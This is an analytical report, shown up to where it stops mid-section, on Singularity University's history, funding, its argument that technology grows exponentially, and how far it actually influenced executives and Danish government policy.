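# Singularity University's influence on how executives and governments think about AI

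## What Singularity University is and who paid for it

Singularity University (SU) is a Californian company that sells courses, conferences and advice about fast-moving technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to company leaders. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Peter Diamandis, a space entrepreneur, founded it in 2008. SU teaches that computing, and whatever comes to depend on it, improves exponentially, by a constant factor in each period. It also teaches that leaders who expect change to continue at its present rate will misjudge what is coming.

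Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), reported from SU's first summer course, found that Kurzweil saw SU as a way to drive this message home to influential people in key industries. Such people did come, but what they took away is harder to establish. Contact with SU, use of its vocabulary, changed decisions and SU's role in those changes each need separate evidence. An official can attend a course and change nothing, and a chief executive can pick up the phrase "exponential technology" at SU or elsewhere and go on making decisions as before. Even where a decision did change, SU may have been one of several causes or not a cause at all.

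Despite its name, SU is not a university; it has no accreditation and confers no degrees. According to Singularity University's help page *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?*, people who finish its Executive Program, a paid course of about a week, can get a transcript and a certificate of completion, but must negotiate any academic credit with their own university. The first summer course had no tests and no papers. Robert Richards, one of the founders, nonetheless told Popular Science that SU was "an academic institution", though not one to rival MIT, and that it would turn brilliant specialists into generalists. Gelles (2009), in the *Financial Times* article *A crash course in emerging technologies*, called SU "pseudo-academic" and thought its founders wanted an institution "meant to legitimise their most extreme thinking".

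### The singularity, and how little of it SU taught

This extreme thinking predates SU. *Time* traced it to the British mathematician I.J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its present name, the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, he described an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", after which our existing models of the world no longer apply. Physicists use the same word for a point where density becomes infinite, such as the centre of a black hole.

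Kurzweil's version is more optimistic. He predicts that computers will reach human intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 people will be able to upload their minds into machines and so live forever. His dates have varied. Shanks (2009), in *Capitalism 1, Transhumanism 0*, found 2030 on Kurzweil's website and roughly 2045 in several interviews. The 2045 prediction depends on his claim that information technology is already growing exponentially, but a person can accept that claim without accepting the prediction. Most of what SU taught concerned exponential growth in information technology.

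Its first executive director, Salim Ismail, had come from Yahoo and had read none of Kurzweil's books. The *Popular Science* reporter thought the students were more interested in starting businesses than in the nature of computing in 2045, though all their final presentations included an exponential curve. The reporter concluded that the link with Kurzweil was mainly marketing, to attract attention and good faculty. Shanks, a critic of transhumanism, likewise thought that SU had moved the singularity to the "back burner" by the end of its first summer. AI had a modest place on the timetable, sharing one of ten subject headings with robotics and cognitive computing. The other headings included biotechnology, energy, space, law and finance.

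Singularity University has long been confused with the Singularity Institute because of their similar names. The institute was a separate research group that began in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. Within a few years it turned to studying the risks of advanced AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two did business once, when Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

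### From a dinner to a summer school

Diamandis came up with the idea for SU. In 1987 he and two friends had started the International Space University, a summer crash course for people going into the space business. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wanted something similar for Kurzweil's subject. He pitched the idea to Kurzweil in late 2007, over dinner by SU's own account. By the middle of 2008 the founders had hired two "architects" to plan the school, and on 20 September they held a founding conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, where they also recruited sponsors. Kurzweil announced SU in February 2009 at TED, an invitation-only conference for leading figures in technology, entertainment and design.

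About 1,200 people applied for the first Graduate Studies Program (GSP), and 40 got in. The course ran for nine weeks that summer (ten in later years). Students first attended ten hours of lectures a day on the technologies, then followed a specialist track, and finally split into four teams. Each team had to devise a project that could affect a billion people within ten years. One proposed printing houses out of concrete. Another built a car-sharing service, later called Getaround, which raised $250,000 from investors by the end of the year.

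Tuition was $25,000, but about two dozen of the 40 students held scholarships. If those covered the full fee, tuition brought in about $400,000 in total. SU needed other money from the start. It also needed a reason for busy people to take an unaccredited school with a strange name seriously, and its backers supplied both the money and the reason, though not equally.

### What NASA and Google gave

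NASA provided a site and the public support of a senior official. On 3 February 2009, NASA (2009) announced that Ames had signed an Enhanced Use Lease with SU, an arrangement that allows a NASA centre to rent property to outside tenants. The announcement mentioned no grant. Some early coverage confused the lease with funding. IEEE Spectrum's *California Dreamin'*, a scornful column in an engineers' magazine, described Google and NASA as jointly "bankrolling" the school.

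NASA caused part of the confusion by listing Pete Worden, the director of Ames, among SU's founders in its announcement. SU's launch release, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), also listed him, and Pae's *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, named Worden, Diamandis and Kurzweil as the people behind the school. NASA then clarified that Worden had hosted the founders' conference, and that he and other Ames staff had given the founders their views on NASA's behalf. It said that no NASA employee had otherwise taken part in running SU, that nobody at Ames had a personal or financial interest in it, and that staff were free to lecture or enrol there, as at other educational institutions.

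NASA's visible support continued after the correction. SpaceNews (2009) published a schedule that listed both Worden and Charles Bolden, the head of NASA, as speakers at SU's first closing ceremony in August 2009. An executive attending a course at a NASA centre was unlikely to ask whether the agency had founded SU or was only renting it space. The address was therefore valuable to SU, but it is weak evidence that NASA agreed with anything SU taught.

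Google's support was more substantial. It was SU's first "Corporate Founder", a rank that cost at least $250,000 according to IEEE Spectrum. *NASA Ames helps Singularity University get off the ground*, a news report from the launch, says Google contributed $250,000. That was a trivial sum for a company with $16 billion in cash, but the *Spectrum* columnist thought the harm to Google's reputation might be less trivial. Google also endorsed SU publicly. Its spokesman Chris DiBona said that SU would "fill a critical need", and two of Google's best-known figures, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the AI researcher Peter Norvig, joined the faculty. Time reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page spoke at SU. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, counted Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin among those who had personally associated themselves with it.

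Google also hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012, more than three years after its first gift to SU. Google was not endorsing SU's courses by hiring him, although anyone who saw its name beside both Kurzweil's and SU's could easily have thought so.

By 2015, six other organizations had joined Google on SU's list of founding corporate partners: the biotechnology company Genentech, the software maker Autodesk, Cisco, Nokia, the venture firm ePlanet Ventures and the Kauffman Foundation, a charity that promotes entrepreneurship. If they all paid the 2009 price in cash, the seven founders together gave at least $1.75 million, but only Google's individual contribution is on record. General Electric and the drug company Celgene were listed lower down, as "corporate partners". Individuals also gave money, including David Rose, who ran a firm serving start-up investors and was one of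 several sponsors who gave $100,000 or more.

### From sponsors to customers

SU began as a non-profit. In 2012 Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication for colleges, reported that SU's leaders were considering a for-profit model and that state records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. SU became a for-profit company in 2013 and kept "Singularity University" as a trade name. The new company was a benefit corporation, a form California allows for businesses with a social purpose. Owners may take profits, but directors must also consider the public good.

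While the plans were still pending, SU had tightened its control over what its students made. Higher Ed Dive reported that SU could now demand part-ownership of software students developed, and could stop alumni from turning a project into a company if they were not "in good standing" or if the business conflicted with SU's mission. Some faculty thought this would keep SU close to new technology, while others thought it would stifle the free exchange of ideas that the school was meant to encourage.

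For a time, the sponsored summer school ran alongside paid courses for executives. In January 2015, Singularity University (2015) announced that Google would give $1.5 million a year for two years to the summer school, the GSP, which by then stood for Global Solutions Program. Sponsored competitions already paid for many of the places, and Google's money made the rest free, so the for-profit company ran its best-known course without charging students. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University* described an executive class of about 80 people on a $12,000 course. If they had all paid in full, that course would have grossed $960,000, nearly two-thirds of what Google later gave in a year.

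In February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that SU had lost Google's annual grant, and linked the dismissal of 14 staff to the loss. Rob Nail, SU's chief executive since 2011, gave a different account in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that Google had "reduced" its funding for the GSP because SU had chosen, months earlier, to postpone and redesign the course, and that the 14 staff had gone because the pause left them without work. He added that Google was still funding another SU programme, for start-ups, and would look at the GSP again once it relaunched.

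In both accounts, Google reduced or ended its funding for the GSP and 14 people lost their jobs, but the accounts differ on which happened first. Nail was in a position to know, but he also had investors to reassure, and he didn't say when Google made its decision or how much funding remained. Even by his account, SU had suspended the course that its charitable reputation depended on.

The same article reported complaints from faculty that SU had become too concerned with profit. By then the critics included Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and academic who had once been an enthusiast. In TechCrunch's *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All* (2010), he wanted leading technologists, academics and politicians to spend a few days at SU so that they would "start thinking big again". *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, by a blogger who writes as Socrates, argued more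 bluntly that SU's one undoubted success was in feeding its own growth, while Khan Academy and Wikipedia educated far more people for the money and with less hype. Nail responded that social impact remained SU's highest priority, alongside "building a sustainable organization", and that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor body. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the predecessor was SU before its change of legal form, and Nail had run it for about two years.

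*Bloomberg Businessweek* also reported allegations of sexual harassment, theft and discrimination at SU. Nail replied that SU tolerated no discrimination or impropriety and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant.

In 2018, just before the article appeared, SU received a $32 million investment led by the aircraft maker Boeing and the investment firm WestRiver, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. That is more than Google's grant would have come to in twenty years. Google's grant had paid for free student places, but investors expect a return, which for SU meant selling more. It licensed its name to partners in Brazil and Australia, and in 2019 it bought the technology news site Futurism.

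SU remained unstable despite the money. In November 2019, its executive chairman, Erik Anderson, wrote to the faculty that SU would cut staff and that Nail was leaving, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. That same year, about a decade after the TED announcement, SU moved its headquarters from the NASA research park to Santa Clara. By then it had also lost Google's grant.

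The company survived by selling to leaders. It says its funding still includes contributions from individuals, investors and corporate partners, but also comes from memberships, programmes and events. Diamandis's invitation-only Abundance360 is now part of the business. Its courses in 2026 are the five-day Executive Program, custom programmes for organisations and a three-day course on biotechnology. The company mentions the summer school only in its own history, where it says Singularity University began "with support from NASA, Google and others".

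## The exponential argument and how executives were taught it

Leaders who paid SU heard about dozens of technologies, but nearly all the lectures supported one argument:

1. Computing has improved by a constant factor in each period for about a century.
2. Other fields, such as medicine and energy, are becoming information technologies and will start to improve in the same way.
3. People nonetheless expect change to continue at the pace they have recently seen.
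4. Leaders therefore act too late, and faster rivals overtake their companies.

Most of the exponential argument comes from Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he calculated how much computing speed $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He cited the human genome project as evidence that other fields follow the same pattern. Critics had estimated from its initial speed that it would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. He also explained that such change surprises people because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they expect change to continue at its recent rate. In DW's *Hyping the future*, the conclusion for business is a warning that corporations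 that miss the changes will be "among the disrupted, rather than the disruptors".

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain the trend. He argues that each generation of a technology helps to build the next, so progress accelerates. In his mathematical version, V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, so both grow exponentially. This result depends mainly on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much engineers already know. If discoveries instead became harder in proportion to existing knowledge, the equation would be dW/dt = k, and computing power per dollar would grow linearly.

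Singularity University still tells leaders that the next 100 years will bring 20,000 years of technological change, and adds that "Ray Kurzweil did the math". *Machines of Loving Grace (2025)*, a critical account, gives the same figure alongside Kurzweil's claim that human life will soon change beyond recognition. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he counted each decade at the rate reached by its end. A century then contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is just under 15,000 years.

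The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a "year of progress". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, asked in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit his curves. One of Kurzweil's charts ran from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology, treating them as the same kind of event. Kurzweil answered, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that adding more points made the trends clearer, and asked whether any calculating device from 1901 could match one from 2001. That is a good defence of the computing curve, which measures speed per dollar, but it does little to support a chart that combines life and technology, because somebody has to decide which events to include.

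### Thirty doublings and the S-curve

Kurzweil often used SU's standard example in speeches, saying that thirty linear steps take you to 30 and thirty exponential steps take you to a billion. *Merely Human?*, Vance's 2010 *New York Times* report, quotes him making this comparison. The exact figure is 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. If the units are metres, the linear steps cover 30 metres and the exponential steps go around the Earth about 26 times. SingularityU Canada (2017), which ran SU's summit in Canada, printed a testimonial from Joost Harinck, a director at Deloitte Netherlands, who said the comparison had "really stuck with me".

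The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the doubling lasts for 30 periods, which is what a leader needs to find out. A quantity could also start at 1 and double at first, but have a limit of 1,000. The usual equation for such an S-curve gives 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ᵗ) after t periods.

| Periods | Pure doubling | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
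| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After five periods, the doubling curve and the S-curve differ by about 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Early data can't be used to estimate the limit either, since a curve with a limit of a million would also be at 32. By the tenth period the difference is obvious, but the S-curve is already halfway to its limit, and a company that invested on the assumption that doubling would continue has spent its money.

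An SU lecture illustrates the problem with extrapolating exponential growth. In 2018 Neil Jacobstein, who chaired AI and robotics at SU, showed a class a New York street full of horses in 1904 and the same street full of cars in 1917. Eklof (2018), a Unitarian minister who took the course, adds in *The Singularity and Me* that the world had 8,000 cars in 1900 and 8 million twenty years later. Another thousandfold rise over the next twenty years would have meant 8 billion cars by 1940, more than three for every person alive. A carmaker in 1920 needed to know when growth would slow, which nobody could have worked out from the photographs.

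Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth normally levels off into an S-curve, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run out. He says the same of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which in 2001 he expected to end by 2019. But he argues that when one method reaches its limits, another takes over, so that successive S-curves form a continuing exponential. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

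The chain holds only if a successor is ready when the old method slows, it improves the same quantity, and somebody pays for it. Four handovers are decent evidence that computing has had a steady supply of successors, but they are not evidence about batteries or drugs. A late successor can ruin a plan even if growth eventually resumes. In the table, a company still waiting for one at period 20 would have about a thousandth of what it expected from pure doubling.

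### The record outside AI, and in AI

Some of the other technologies that SU taught did improve exponentially. According to the figures Eklof took home, the price of solar power fell from $77 to 30 cents a unit between 1980 and 2018. The price halved about eight times, but each halving took nearly five years on average, while Kurzweil's computers had been doubling their value for money every year.

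The forecasts about biology and transport did worse. In 2010 Andrew Hessel, a biologist who lectured at SU, told executives that building a bacterium would be a junior-high project in ten years. Jason Bobe of the Personal Genome Project said that machines for reading genomes would be "in your kitchen next to the toaster". Sixteen years later, neither has happened. Reading a genome did become far cheaper, but few people wanted to do it at home. The Daily Beast's *Singularity University, the Harvard of Silicon Valley* reports Diamandis's prediction that self-driving cars would eliminate all driving deaths within a decade. Most of that decade has passed, and cars still kill large numbers of people. Eklof came away thinking that the driverless car already existed and that it was "just a matter of waiting for mass production and regulations to catch up", but the wait has been long.

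The exponential argument has held up best in AI. For most of SU's history, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI seemed far too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most were too slow. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

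Todd's account of his own mistakes supports part of SU's case. Although he was more bullish than most, he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He writes that he had not fully appreciated that on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. SU's opening lecture taught nearly the same lesson, which Todd needed even though he writes regularly about AI progress.

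With three years to go, 2029 is a respectable forecast. Kurzweil was less accurate about how AI would get there. In 2001 he thought the best way to develop the software of intelligence was to copy the brain, first by slicing and scanning frozen brains and later by sending robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries. Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at the time of use and better scaffolding for agents, none of which requires scanning a brain. But Kurzweil also predicted that computers would learn to read by themselves in the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature, which is close to how companies now train language models.

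None of this establishes a general law. AI could have improved quickly because chips got cheaper, companies spent far more on them and researchers found methods that worked, regardless of progress in genomes and cars. It also doesn't show that the business advice was good. Diamandis told executives that "Everyone's core business will eventually go to zero", and when they asked how people could stay relevant, he suggested they "bring in half a dozen 23-year-olds". Todd found no large effects of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, and he had expected none so soon. A company that ran down a profitable business in 2018 could have been right about AI and still lost a lot of money.

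### The Executive Program

Executives usually met the argument in the Executive Program. Vance visited in the spring of 2010, when about 30 people, almost all of them men, had each paid $15,000 for nine days. They included the author of an investment newsletter, the head of an Argentine investment firm and the director of trends and foresight at the insurer State Farm. The Daily Beast later counted 98 executives from 44 countries in one class, at $14,000 each. *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems (2018)*, the *Bloomberg Businessweek* article on SU's loss of Google's grant, gave a price of $14,500 for a week.

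Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* lists the next class, in May 2027, at $15,900 for five days. The price per day has almost doubled since 2010, from about $1,700 to $3,200. The university's *The Singularity Exponential Executive Program* advertised an earlier version at $14,900, with an average class size of 80. The limit is now 120.

In 2010 the executives' days began at dawn with group exercise. Coursework ran until about nine at night, followed by wine, popcorn and philosophy until midnight or later. A former Google chef cooked meals that SU billed as "life extending". Between lectures the executives test-drove Tesla cars, took a genetic test and toured companies. Google's Sergey Brin mingled with them through a wheeled robot that showed his face on a screen, and by the sixth day its whirring was interrupting lectures.

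The present course spends its first day on why exponential change matters, the next two on what the technologies are, and the last two on how to use them at work. The opening session covers how to recognise exponential growth and why linear thinking makes leaders miss threats. Later sessions include a robotics lab tour, a workshop where participants build an AI and look for the gap between what they intended and what they made, and an exercise in mapping the knock-on effects of a trend. On the last day, participants turn what they learned into next steps in a session called "The Monday Problem". Only four of the 25 sessions in SU's sample timetable have AI in their titles, though several others also involve it.

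This order is persuasive because participants learn to see exponential curves on the first morning, then spend two days looking at technologies chosen to show them. Still, the course is more cautious than the 2010 lectures. The transport session is billed as a way to "cut through the hype" about self-driving vehicles, and in one simulation each team makes a decision and then watches its critical assumption fail.

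Participants took away different things. Most of the executives Vance met cared less about living forever than about their next venture or investment. Robin Tedder, a Scottish baron with a vineyard in Australia, thought the main benefit was networking. Eddie Ng, a participant, wrote *Ten Lessons Learned from Singularity University's Executive Program*, which the course's moderator posted. Some of his advice is usable, such as asking before a major decision what happens when everything it touches becomes digital and exponentially cheaper. More drastically, he concluded that AI would replace anything repetitive, that there would be no more managers and that most of his friends would soon be out of a job.

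Eklof, a columnist for the printing-industry site WhatTheyThink, wrote in *Get Comfortable with Change* (2015) that SU had replaced his narrow lens on the world with a wide-angle one. He attended with more than 90 executives from 34 countries and left with hope about climate change and poverty, as well as plans for a worldwide voting platform. He mentioned AI taking over the world among the "frightening possibilities" he had no time to go into. A classmate sent him a photograph of a placard that read, in part, "Spread the Gospel".

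All these people describe a changed outlook, and there is no reason to doubt them. But Ng wrote before the course ended, and Eklof and the columnist wrote within about a week of its end, which is too soon to know whether the new outlook would last.

### From the classroom to consulting and investment

SU's commercial response to that difficulty was to bring in consultants. In March 2013 it formed a three-year alliance, the Innovation Partnership Program, with the consultancy Deloitte and the XPRIZE Foundation, a prize-competition organiser that Diamandis also chaired. More than 60 senior people from 30 companies, including Google, Shell, Hershey and Sprint, came to the first four-day meeting. Seats started at $250,000, according to Engadget's *X Prize Innovation Partnership Program gets official, lets companies bankroll breakthroughs* (2013), and the aim was to turn "linear" organisations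 into "exponential" ones. Sprint's chief executive said it was "worth every minute". The case studies included Quirky, a company that crowdsourced inventions and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

Deloitte led a session on how to put the ideas into practice. Singularity University (2013) also announced that SU and XPRIZE would refer their clients to Deloitte for consulting. The people warning executives that their companies were in danger thus had an arrangement with a firm that charged for help. They were open about the arrangement, but it is a reason to discount the partners' enthusiasm for each other. Singularity University (2017) quoted a Deloitte executive as saying that more than 1,300 Deloitte clients had taken part in SU programmes since 2014, a figure that measures little more than contact. Deloitte was by then a founding member of SU's Dutch branch, so Harinck, who was enthusiastic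 about the thirty steps, worked for a business partner of SU.

Salim Ismail, SU's first executive director, turned the argument into a management manual. In *Exponential Organizations* (2014), he and his co-authors defined such an organisation as one whose methods exploit accelerating technologies to produce at least ten times the output of its peers. They recommended a grand purpose, on-demand staff, rented assets, crowds, algorithms and small autonomous teams. Their best-known examples, such as Airbnb and Uber, had already succeeded, so readers cannot tell how many firms used the same methods and failed. Ismail's warnings have since become starker. On the Digital Disruption podcast *The AI Comet Has Struck* (2026), he argued that most organisations will not survive AI, which he said was doubling every eight to ten weeks. At that rate it would grow roughly 40 to 90 times in a year, but AI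 is not a single quantity, so the claim means little until someone specifies what is doubling.

SU held separate events for investors. Its Exponential Finance Summit drew more than 700 bankers, insurers, advisers and venture capitalists to New York for three days in June 2017. By early 2018, SU was considering buying Abundance360, a seminar business Diamandis had started on his own, and planned 18 conferences for the year, up from 10. Investors can act on a forecast faster than a large company can, but SU's argument leaves out most of what they need. An investor who knows that a technology will improve a thousandfold still does not know which firm will profit, or whether its share price already reflects the improvement.

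### Decisions that companies credit to SU

The evidence that SU changed what companies did consists of testimonials, except for one case at the hardware chain Lowe's. Nobody appears to have compared companies that sent executives to SU with similar companies that did not. SU says more than 80% of participants could apply what they learned, but "apply" could mean anything from launching a product to using an idea in a presentation. It also claims more than 15,000 alumni of the Executive Program. At 100 people a class, that would take 150 classes, or about nine a year since 2009, while SU lists two for 2027.

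The most detailed testimonial comes from Bill Yeargin, chief executive of Correct Craft, a century-old boat builder. In a case study published by Singularity University, he says the course "brought clarity to where the world was headed" and credits it with a more disciplined approach to innovation. He presumably means it, since he went back a second time and brought others. But SU was advertising its course, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company's approach became more disciplined.

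Lowe's innovation lab worked with a start-up called Fellow Robots on OSHbot, a shop robot that could scan a customer's spare part with a 3D camera and lead the customer to the right shelf. Lowe's said in *The Future of Shopping has Arrived and its Name is OSHbot* that the partnership began through SU Labs, an SU programme that introduced corporate innovation teams to start-ups. In *Lowe's Introduces LoweBot*, Lowe's Innovation Labs gave SU Labs the same credit for a successor, and Fortune (2017) reported that LoweBots had started guiding customers to screwdrivers and looking up information about paint. This is better evidence than a testimonial on SU's own website, because the customer named SU's part in a specific project and a magazine confirmed that the robots existed. However, SU's part was an introduction, and Lowe's had set up a lab to look for such technology, so it might have found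 a robot maker without SU's help.

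## Its dealings with governments

Singularity University reaches officials much as it reaches executives, by selling them places on a course. It recommends its week-long Executive Program to "senior executives, founders, and policymakers" on the program's page, but its figure of 15,000 alumni does not separate officials from business people. Some of its lecturers also advise governments independently. Carlo van de Weijer, who directs an AI institute in Eindhoven, advises ministries on transport. Rob Nail, Singularity University's former chief executive, now teaches on the course and advises governments on exponential technology. Their biographies do not name any ministry or any advice that a ministry followed.

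Other officials meet SU at public events. In May 2013 its founding director, Salim Ismail, and a colleague, David Roberts, spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy institute. According to the Atlantic Council's *Disruptive Technologies Prompt Concerns About Privacy, Unemployment* (2013), Ismail named digitisation, dematerialisation and democratisation as major trends. The Atlantic Council is close to American policymakers but is not part of the government, so the event shows only contact with the policy world. SU also holds two-day summits around the world with local organisers. *Chronicle of the Singularity University Italy Summit 2017* (2017), a report on the blog of UOC, a Catalan university, covers the Italian one. In June 2026, SU's web page for the Middle East advertised the same $15,900 week in California.

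The evidence from Denmark is much better. A minister and a state agency dealt with SU directly, and the government published the programmes, membership and budgets of the council that SU's chief executive supposedly took part in.

### A minister's visit and a Copenhagen branch

SU had an audience in Denmark before any minister showed an interest in it. In September 2016 a business college, Cphbusiness (2016), filled a Copenhagen hall with students, staff and companies for a "Future Summit". Both keynote speakers, Roberts and Raymond McCauley, came from SU. Former SU students in Copenhagen also had an association. According to *History of the Singularity University and Artificial Intelligence*, one of its founders was Føhns, who gave talks on SU and AI and worked as the presenter of a technology programme on national public radio.

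In late February 2017 Denmark's foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, visited Silicon Valley on his first US trip as minister. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark stepping up tech diplomacy in Silicon Valley* listed SU with Apple and IBM among the "key players" he wanted closer ties with. About a week later SU announced a Copenhagen branch, its second outside Silicon Valley. Invest in Denmark's *Singularity University establishes new organisation in Denmark* quoted Samuelsen as saying that SU had been "the first item on my agenda – and with good reason", and that the branch would help prepare Denmark for the future.

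SingularityU Denmark was to occupy 5,000 square metres in Copenhagen Science City, a research district whose partners include the city, the regional government and the university. The branch would sell customised programmes to public organisations and companies. Invest in Denmark, the state agency that attracts foreign business, said that it and Denmark's innovation centre in Silicon Valley had "close ties" with SU and were supporting the new branch, but it mentioned no grant.

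Here a state went beyond contact and acted on SU's behalf. But winning foreign investment is the agency's job, and ministers tend to praise organisations that open offices in their country. The Copenhagen Post (2017) described the branch as proof that the trip had "already paid dividends". Denmark wanted investment from SU, so Samuelsen's compliments are poor evidence that SU had changed his mind.

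The trip was also meant to promote Denmark's plan to send an ambassador to the technology industry, a new idea that attracted attention abroad. Fortune (2017) reported the plan on 6 February, some weeks before Samuelsen arrived, so his visit to SU was not its source. The government's stated reason was that companies such as Google and Apple now affected Denmark as much as other countries did. This argument concerns corporate power and does not depend on SU's claims about exponential technological change.

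In October Singularity University held its first Copenhagen summit, at the city's opera house, and billed it as an event "for exponential thinkers".

### The Disruption Council

Invest in Denmark's announcement also said that Nail had "recently participated in the Danish government's Disruption Council". If so, this was the closest SU came to Danish policymaking. The council's task was to advise the government on how Denmark should respond to new technology and globalisation. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, chaired it, and its other members were seven ministers and 32 outside members, including union leaders, chief executives, academics and a film director.

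Nail cannot have attended a meeting of the council by the time of the announcement, which came out around the beginning of March 2017, because the council first met on 15 May. *The Disruption Council*, a set of slides by Thormann from the employment ministry, gives 1 May as the date of its formal establishment. Nail may have gone to a preparatory event, or the agency may have used the council's name loosely for some other discussion with the government.

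He does not appear in the programmes of the first two meetings either. The council, Disruptionrådet in Danish, opened with talks by a macroeconomist, a former adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron, the head of the Danish digitisation agency and the chairman of a government panel on digital growth. Neither SU nor Samuelsen had a seat on the council. Nor was the council a result of Samuelsen's trip, since Thormann's timeline for it starts with the government's platform of November 2016.

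The council did hear SU's favourite word, "exponential". For its June meeting, Disruptionrådet (2017) booked the futurist Gerd Leonhard to speak for half an hour on "Exponential transformation ahead". The programme describes him as the founder of his own agency and mentions no tie to SU. Four Danish specialists on AI, big data, blockchain and robots followed him.

The council's founding pamphlet, the Danish Ministry of Employment's *Forlæns ind i fremtiden* ("Forwards into the Future", 2017), credits its main idea, "disruption", to the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen rather than to SU. Christensen used the word for small companies that enter a market with cheaper or inferior products, or serve customers whom the established firms overlook, and then take over the market. The pamphlet used it more broadly, applying it even to the combine harvester. Jan Damsgaard, one of the few academics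 on the council, also cited Christensen when he explained disruption in the Copenhagen Business School's *CBS professor will lead us safely through disruption*. The pamphlet's ten "digital opportunities" include AI, 3D printing, self-driving cars, blockchain and quantum computers. The list resembles the subjects SU teaches, but so does almost any list of new technologies from 2017.

Nearly two years later, the Danish Government published its follow-up report, *Prepared for the future of work* (2019), which does not mention SU, the singularity or exponential change. The nearest thing to SU's argument is a remark by the business minister that digital change was happening at a "faster-than-ever pace".

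One policy does sound like SU: the government planned a prize competition, called a "Grand Challenge", for research-based solutions to big problems. The World Economic Forum's page on SU gives its mission as applying exponential technologies to "humanity's grand challenges", and Diamandis's XPRIZE Foundation runs prize competitions. But the phrase was already common, and the Pentagon's research agency had used it for a race between driverless vehicles in 2004. The competition was also a small part of the spending. It was to cost 29.7 million kroner, roughly 0.2 per cent of the about 14 billion that the report lists for council-related initiatives from 2018 to 2022.

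The report's conclusions are much milder than SU's predictions, such as Diamandis's claim that every core business would go to zero. In general, the council did not find that technological change required Denmark to take "a whole new direction". The report cites research by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which found that 7 to 10 per cent of workers faced a high risk of significant change through automation, and it predicts that very few jobs will disappear entirely. The resulting policies mostly adjust existing institutions: more vocational training, retraining for adults, unemployment insurance that covers freelancers, and an agreement that Airbnb will report its hosts' income to the tax authority. For AI, the government set aside 60 million kroner over four years for a national strategy that stresses ethics and responsible use.

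The council's central forecast was also of a kind that SU teaches people to distrust. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 40 per cent of Danish working hours could be automated by 2055, counting only technology "already known today". An SU lecturer would have objected that technology would keep improving over nearly four decades. The report does not raise this objection, which would have been a good one given how far AI has come since.

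The follow-up report lists the technology ambassador among initiatives based "among other things" on the council's discussions, although the government had announced the post about three months before it set up the council. This is a reason to doubt official credit in general, and to give little weight to a line in a press release about Nail's participation.

### Rising curves at Danish technology events

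Officials could still have picked up SU's ideas outside the council without naming SU in a report. Hockenhull and Cohn (2021), in *Hot air & corporate sociotechnical imaginaries*, studied technology events of the kind where this might happen. Over a year in 2017 and 2018, they attended more than 30 in and around Copenhagen, from small workshops to large conferences. The hosts included ministries, municipalities, unions, universities and companies. They took notes and photographs, collected slides and talked to other participants. They then sorted the events by format, topic and "sociotechnical imaginary", a scholars' term for a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that technology will bring.

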